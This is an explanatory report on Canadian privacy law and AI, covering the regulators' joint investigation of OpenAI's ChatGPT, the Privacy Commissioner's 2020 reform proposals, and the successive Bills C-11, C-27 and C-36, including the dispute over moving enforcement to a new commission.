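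Quebec's regulator also objected that ChatGPT trained on users' chats by default. Since September 2023, Quebec law has required technology products with privacy settings to start at the most private one. OpenAI said the rule was about disclosing information to outsiders, while training was an internal use. The regulator answered that privacy settings also cover collection and use, and that a model might reveal something from one user's chats to another user. It recommended leaving training off until the user turns it on. It also found OpenAI's archive of old training data unacceptable unless the company either tells users about it when collecting their information, or destroys or anonymizes the information once it has served its original purpose.

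### What OpenAI promised, and how people responded

OpenAI agreed to publish, alongside the report, a blog post explaining to Canadians how it uses their information. A company spokesperson told paNOW that OpenAI had done so. OpenAI's other commitments had deadlines.

By 6 August 2026, OpenAI was to:

- explain the sources of its training data more fully in plain language; and
- tell people using ChatGPT without an account, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them, and that they should not share sensitive information.

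By 6 November 2026, it was to:

- make exported data easier to read, and explain how to challenge what is in it;
- confirm that it has strong controls to keep archived datasets out of model development, and keep reviewing whether it still needs them; and
- test a safeguard under which its models would refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives who are not public figures themselves.

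Both deadlines have passed, but it is unclear whether OpenAI met them. The company promised to send the regulators quarterly reports with evidence until it had met every commitment, but did not promise to publish those reports.

In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* at the news conference on 6 May, Dufresne (2026) defended the outcome, saying the measures would address his concerns under PIPEDA and significantly limit the personal information used to train new models. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026), he also said that the investigation had identified privacy issues "early". The investigation did start early, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, but its findings came three years later.

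Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, was harsher on OpenAI. In *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), she said the company did not seem to have given privacy compliance enough thought, and called this "very troubling". Privacy law had covered Canadian companies for nearly two decades when ChatGPT came out.

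The two offices also described the remedy differently. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* states as fact that OpenAI developed its current models with the new safeguards. Alberta's version says that OpenAI "has indicated" this. Alberta's wording fits the evidence better, since OpenAI had not let any of the regulators examine its systems.

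In the report, the British Columbia and Alberta regulators left their findings unresolved but did not order OpenAI to do anything. They joined the recommendations and agreed to help monitor the company's progress. Quebec's regulator said it would consider that progress when deciding whether to investigate further or issue orders.

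## What the two commissioners asked Parliament to change

In January 2020, three years before it began investigating ChatGPT, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) under Therrien published *Consultation on the OPC’s Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence*. In it, the office concluded that PIPEDA "falls short in its application to AI systems" and made eleven proposals for changing the law.

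Under PIPEDA, a company should say why it is collecting personal information, collect no more than it needs for that purpose, and get consent. Machine learning makes each of these harder. A company may learn what its data is useful for only after a model finds a pattern in it, and models generally improve with more data. The paper cited the British privacy regulator's response that finding a use for data later does not justify having collected it. But the OPC was willing to consider alternatives to consent.

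The OPC proposed that Parliament define AI in the law and recognize privacy as a human right. People would be able to object to automated decisions and learn the reasoning behind them. Companies would have to build privacy and human rights into their systems from the start, trace data through them, and prove on request that they were complying. In return, the law would be more flexible where consent was impracticable or where a company had de-identified the data by removing details that identify people. The OPC would be able to inspect companies without waiting for a complaint, issue binding orders and impose fines.

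The OPC received 86 submissions, held meetings in Montreal and Toronto, and commissioned a report from Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University. It published its final recommendations on 12 November 2020.

### More freedom to use data, in return for more rights

*A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes consent as both too weak and too rigid. Few people can understand a long privacy policy, so a company can get consent to something unreasonable. And a company that needs consent for every new use of personal data may have to give up research that would benefit the public.

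The OPC therefore recommended three new exceptions to consent:

- **Research and statistics.** A company could use de-identified information for its own internal research, including training AI, without consent. PIPEDA's rules on stating a purpose and limiting the amount of data would not apply either.
- **Compatible purposes.** A company could reuse information for a new purpose with a "direct and relevant" connection to the original one.
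- **Legitimate commercial interests.** This was a general exception for reasonable uses that nobody had foreseen when Parliament wrote the law.

Before using any of them, a company would have to complete a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how the company would reduce them. It would also have to weigh its purpose against the rights of the people affected.

Suppose a lender wanted to use old loan files to train a model that predicts who will default. Under the research exception, it could de-identify the files and use them without contacting its former customers. If it then used the model to reject an applicant, the applicant could demand a meaningful explanation and contest the decision before a human reviewer. The lender could not cite trade secrets to avoid explaining. It would have to keep records of the information it had used, and the OPC could inspect them.

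The OPC insisted that the exception for commercial interests come with stronger rights and enforcement. The company itself would weigh its interests against people's privacy, so without inspections and fines, perhaps nobody else would check the result.

The OPC also argued that a new exception was better than "stretching or distorting the concept of implied consent" until it became meaningless. Parliament never passed the exception. In 2026 the OPC accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent to train future models on scraped data, which is uncomfortably close to what Therrien's office had warned against.

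### What changed between January and November

Most respondents opposed defining AI because they thought any definition would become outdated as the technology changed. The OPC dropped the idea and tied the new rights to "automated decision-making" instead. It wanted this term to cover decisions that also involve a person. European law limits some protections to decisions made "solely" by automated means, and the OPC worried that companies could avoid such a rule by adding a token human step.

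The right to object became a narrower right to contest. Cofone (2020), in *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*, explains that respondents considered a right to object expensive and sometimes technically impossible. A right to contest only requires a person to review the decision.

In January, the OPC had also suggested public filings about algorithms, similar to those that companies make to the American securities regulator. Cofone advised against them because of the cost to companies, and the OPC had dropped them by November. It had also dropped a proposal for independent audits throughout an AI system's life, with fines for auditors who negligently approved unlawful practices. Without outside auditors, the OPC would have to do more of the checking itself.

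The OPC also relaxed its conditions for using personal information without consent. The January proposal would have required a company to first show that it had considered asking for consent and found it impracticable, and to publish its privacy impact assessment. The November recommendations dropped both conditions but still required the assessment.

Cofone, the OPC's own expert, had recommended a narrower exception for the "public good", which he defined to exclude activities that were simply of commercial interest. The OPC replied, in effect, that PIPEDA is a law about commerce and that commercial and public interests can overlap. Cofone's version would be harder to abuse, but many ordinary AI products would probably not qualify for it.

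### Objections from both sides

Businesses strongly supported more freedom to use de-identified data for research, while some academics, nonprofits and civil society groups opposed it. Someone may be able to re-identify a person by combining the remaining details with public information. Cofone pointed out that de-identified data can also cause harm when no one is re-identified, because a model trained on records without names can still learn to treat women, or people from a particular neighbourhood, worse. He and the OPC therefore wanted the law to keep covering de-identified data and to ban re-identification.

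Some respondents objected that companies cannot explain every AI system and that explanations could expose trade secrets. Cofone answered that a company can always give some explanation, such as what information it used and what kind of decision it made, and that it can explain one decision without revealing the whole model. His answer addresses trade secrets better than it addresses the difficulty of explaining some systems. A rejected applicant who knows what information went into a neural network still does not know why she was rejected, and Cofone himself wanted explanations detailed enough for people to contest decisions.

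Enforcement was less divisive. Cofone reports that 74% of responses supported giving the OPC the power to issue orders and fines, and that 67% of respondents supported a duty to trace data. The people and organizations chose whether to respond, so these figures are little guide to public opinion. Cofone also suggested fines of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and letting people sue companies directly. The OPC's recommendations did not specify an amount for fines or include a right to sue.

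### Therrien and Bill C-11

The government introduced Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020, five days after the OPC published its recommendations, so the recommendations are very unlikely to have influenced the text. The bill would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules and given people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but not a right to contest them. The OPC would have been able to issue orders, and a new tribunal would have decided on penalties.

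Therrien told Parliament in May 2021 that the bill was "a step back overall" from the existing law. It contained broad new exceptions to consent but did not recognize privacy as a human right, and its penalties did not cover violations of the consent rules. He had offered companies more flexibility in return for stronger rights and accountability, and thought the bill gave them the flexibility without enough of either. The bill died when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election.

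### Dufresne, Bill C-27 and AIDA

The government tried again with Bill C-27 in June 2022, the month Dufresne took office. The bill combined a revised privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first attempt at a general AI statute. AIDA would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Under the original text, an official in the minister's department would have been the main enforcer.

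In September 2022, Dufresne welcomed the bill's introduction but would not reveal his position until Parliament debated it, according to Tech Newsday's *Federal privacy commissioner silent on proposed new privacy act for businesses* (2022). By May 2023, he was calling the privacy reforms "a step in the right direction" that needed to go further, Tech Newsday's *Proposed overhaul of Canada’s private sector privacy law* (2023) reported. This was much more favourable than Therrien's assessment of C-11, but Dufresne repeated the OPC's request that the law recognize privacy as a fundamental right.

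His written submission made 15 recommendations, several of which mattered for AI. He wanted companies to complete privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities. This would have filled a gap in AIDA, which defined harm as physical or psychological injury, damage to property, or economic loss. The definition would not have covered a system that exposed someone's private life without causing any of these.

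He also wanted companies to explain, on request, every prediction, recommendation or decision that an automated system made about a person, as well as any profiling. C-27 required an explanation only if the result could have a significant impact on the person. But people may need the explanation to find out how much a decision affected them. For example, a shopper who sees a higher price may not know that a profile produced it.

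Dufresne asked for more freedom to work with other Canadian regulators, since an AI case can involve privacy, competition and human rights at once. He also wanted penalties for companies that use information for inappropriate purposes, and a quicker review of his decisions than going through the bill's tribunal and then the courts. He argued for these changes before the House of Commons industry committee in October 2023. That month the government offered to amend the bill to recognize privacy as a fundamental right.

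The committee was still studying C-27 when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 and the bill died (Gowling WLG, 2026). AIDA, which was part of the bill, died with it.

### Dufresne's testimony on AI regulation

A year later, the House ethics committee was studying how to regulate AI. In his opening statement on 2 February 2026, published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Dufresne argued that AI relies on personal information, so "privacy legislation should, in my view, be at the heart of AI regulation." He again asked for privacy to be recognized as a fundamental right, and for legal duties to design products with privacy in mind and to assess the risks of high-impact data processing.

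Dufresne said his recent investigations had shown that Canadian law could deal with serious privacy problems. After a joint investigation, for example, TikTok had begun improving its privacy practices, especially for children. But he also said the law needed modernizing. Both claims can be true because TikTok was cooperating, and PIPEDA is weakest when a company refuses to cooperate.

Dufresne also told the MPs that companies would gain a commercial advantage from using AI responsibly, because Canadians were worried about their privacy. In an OPC survey the year before, 83% of Canadians were concerned about it when using AI tools, and most said they were less willing to share personal information than five years earlier.

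Dufresne's statement was narrower than Therrien's 2020 programme. He said companies should be open about their use of AI and accountable for decisions such as whether to give someone a loan or a job, but he did not list a right to contest those decisions among his proposed amendments.

### Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the federal minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes it as the third attempt in six years to reform the privacy law. The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It does not revive AIDA, so Canada would still have no general AI statute.

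According to DLA Piper (2026), companies would have to disclose their use of automated decision systems, as they would have under C-27. Gowling WLG also lists provisions on explaining automated decisions and having a person review them. Human review, which neither earlier bill included, is close to the right to contest that Therrien's office wanted.

For AI developers, the rules on consent may matter more. Baker McKenzie (2026) expects the bill to give companies more flexibility through an exception for legitimate interests. Depending on its conditions, the exception might let developers train models on personal information without having to argue that people had given implied consent.

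The Government of Canada (2026) lists maximum penalties of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and $25 million or 5% for the most serious offences. Both earlier bills had the same limits. The larger change is that the regulator could impose the lower tier of penalties without going to a tribunal. Therrien's office asked for this power in 2020, but the OPC would no longer be the regulator.

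| OPC request in 2020 | Bill C-11 (2020) | Bill C-27 (2022) | Bill C-36 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize privacy as a human right | No | Not in the original text; the government offered to add it in 2023 | Yes, as a fundamental right |
| Exception to consent for legitimate commercial interests | No general exception, but a list of permitted business activities | Yes | Yes |
| Right to an explanation of automated decisions | Yes | Only for decisions with a potentially significant impact | Yes |
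| Right to contest automated decisions | No | No | Human review |
| Binding orders from the OPC | Yes | Yes | Orders from a new commission |
| Fines from the OPC | A tribunal would decide | A tribunal would decide | Fines from a new commission |

### The dispute over who should enforce the law

Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer at Gowling WLG, finds C-36 broadly similar to C-27 apart from the choice of regulator in Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul* (2026). A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over private-sector privacy from the OPC, and one of its members, a Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would lead the work. According to Blakes, Cabinet would appoint this commissioner, and the OPC would keep responsibility only for the public-sector Privacy Act.

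The commission would also enforce the Digital Safety Act, a proposed online safety law in Bill C-34. The Government of Canada says having one body for both would make the rules more coherent and bring together expertise on problems such as age checks, synthetic content and children's safety online.

Grok's sexualized deepfakes are a good example of such an overlap, since they both misuse personal information and endanger people online. But the OPC handled that case quickly. It lacked the power to enforce its main recommendation, and Parliament could give it that power without creating a new commission.

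Critics mainly worry about the commission's independence. The campaign group OpenMedia objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to Solomon, the minister also responsible for attracting foreign AI investment. He would thus have an interest in the success of some of the companies the commission regulates. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, answers to Parliament.

A regulator can be appointed by Cabinet without taking orders from ministers. Cabinet also appoints the members of Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, which has binding powers. But the OPC is already independent, and the government, in arguing for coherence, does not explain why privacy enforcement has to lose that independence. Parliament could instead require the two regulators to cooperate, which is close to what Dufresne requested in 2023.

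David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, also opposes the transfer. The title of his interview on law professor Michael Geist's podcast, Law Bytes' *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner*, calls it "unnecessarily risky policy". Some experts, however, praised the plan in Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*.

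On the day Solomon introduced the bill, Dufresne (2026) called it "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*. He welcomed its recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, its attention to children's best interests, its mandatory privacy impact assessments and its stronger enforcement powers. He noted that his office would lose its private-sector role but did not say whether he supported this, and he promised to give Parliament his views later. His position is awkward because any objection could look like a defence of his own office.

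The Parliament of Canada's record for *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* shows that the bill was awaiting debate at second reading in the House of Commons in late August 2026. It had not become law by early December. Bill C-34 is further along. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a House committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings on it, starting in mid-November.

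Even if Parliament passes C-36, the law is not expected to take effect until about 2030, according to an estimate by Geist cited in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Until then, the OPC will have to keep applying PIPEDA to AI.
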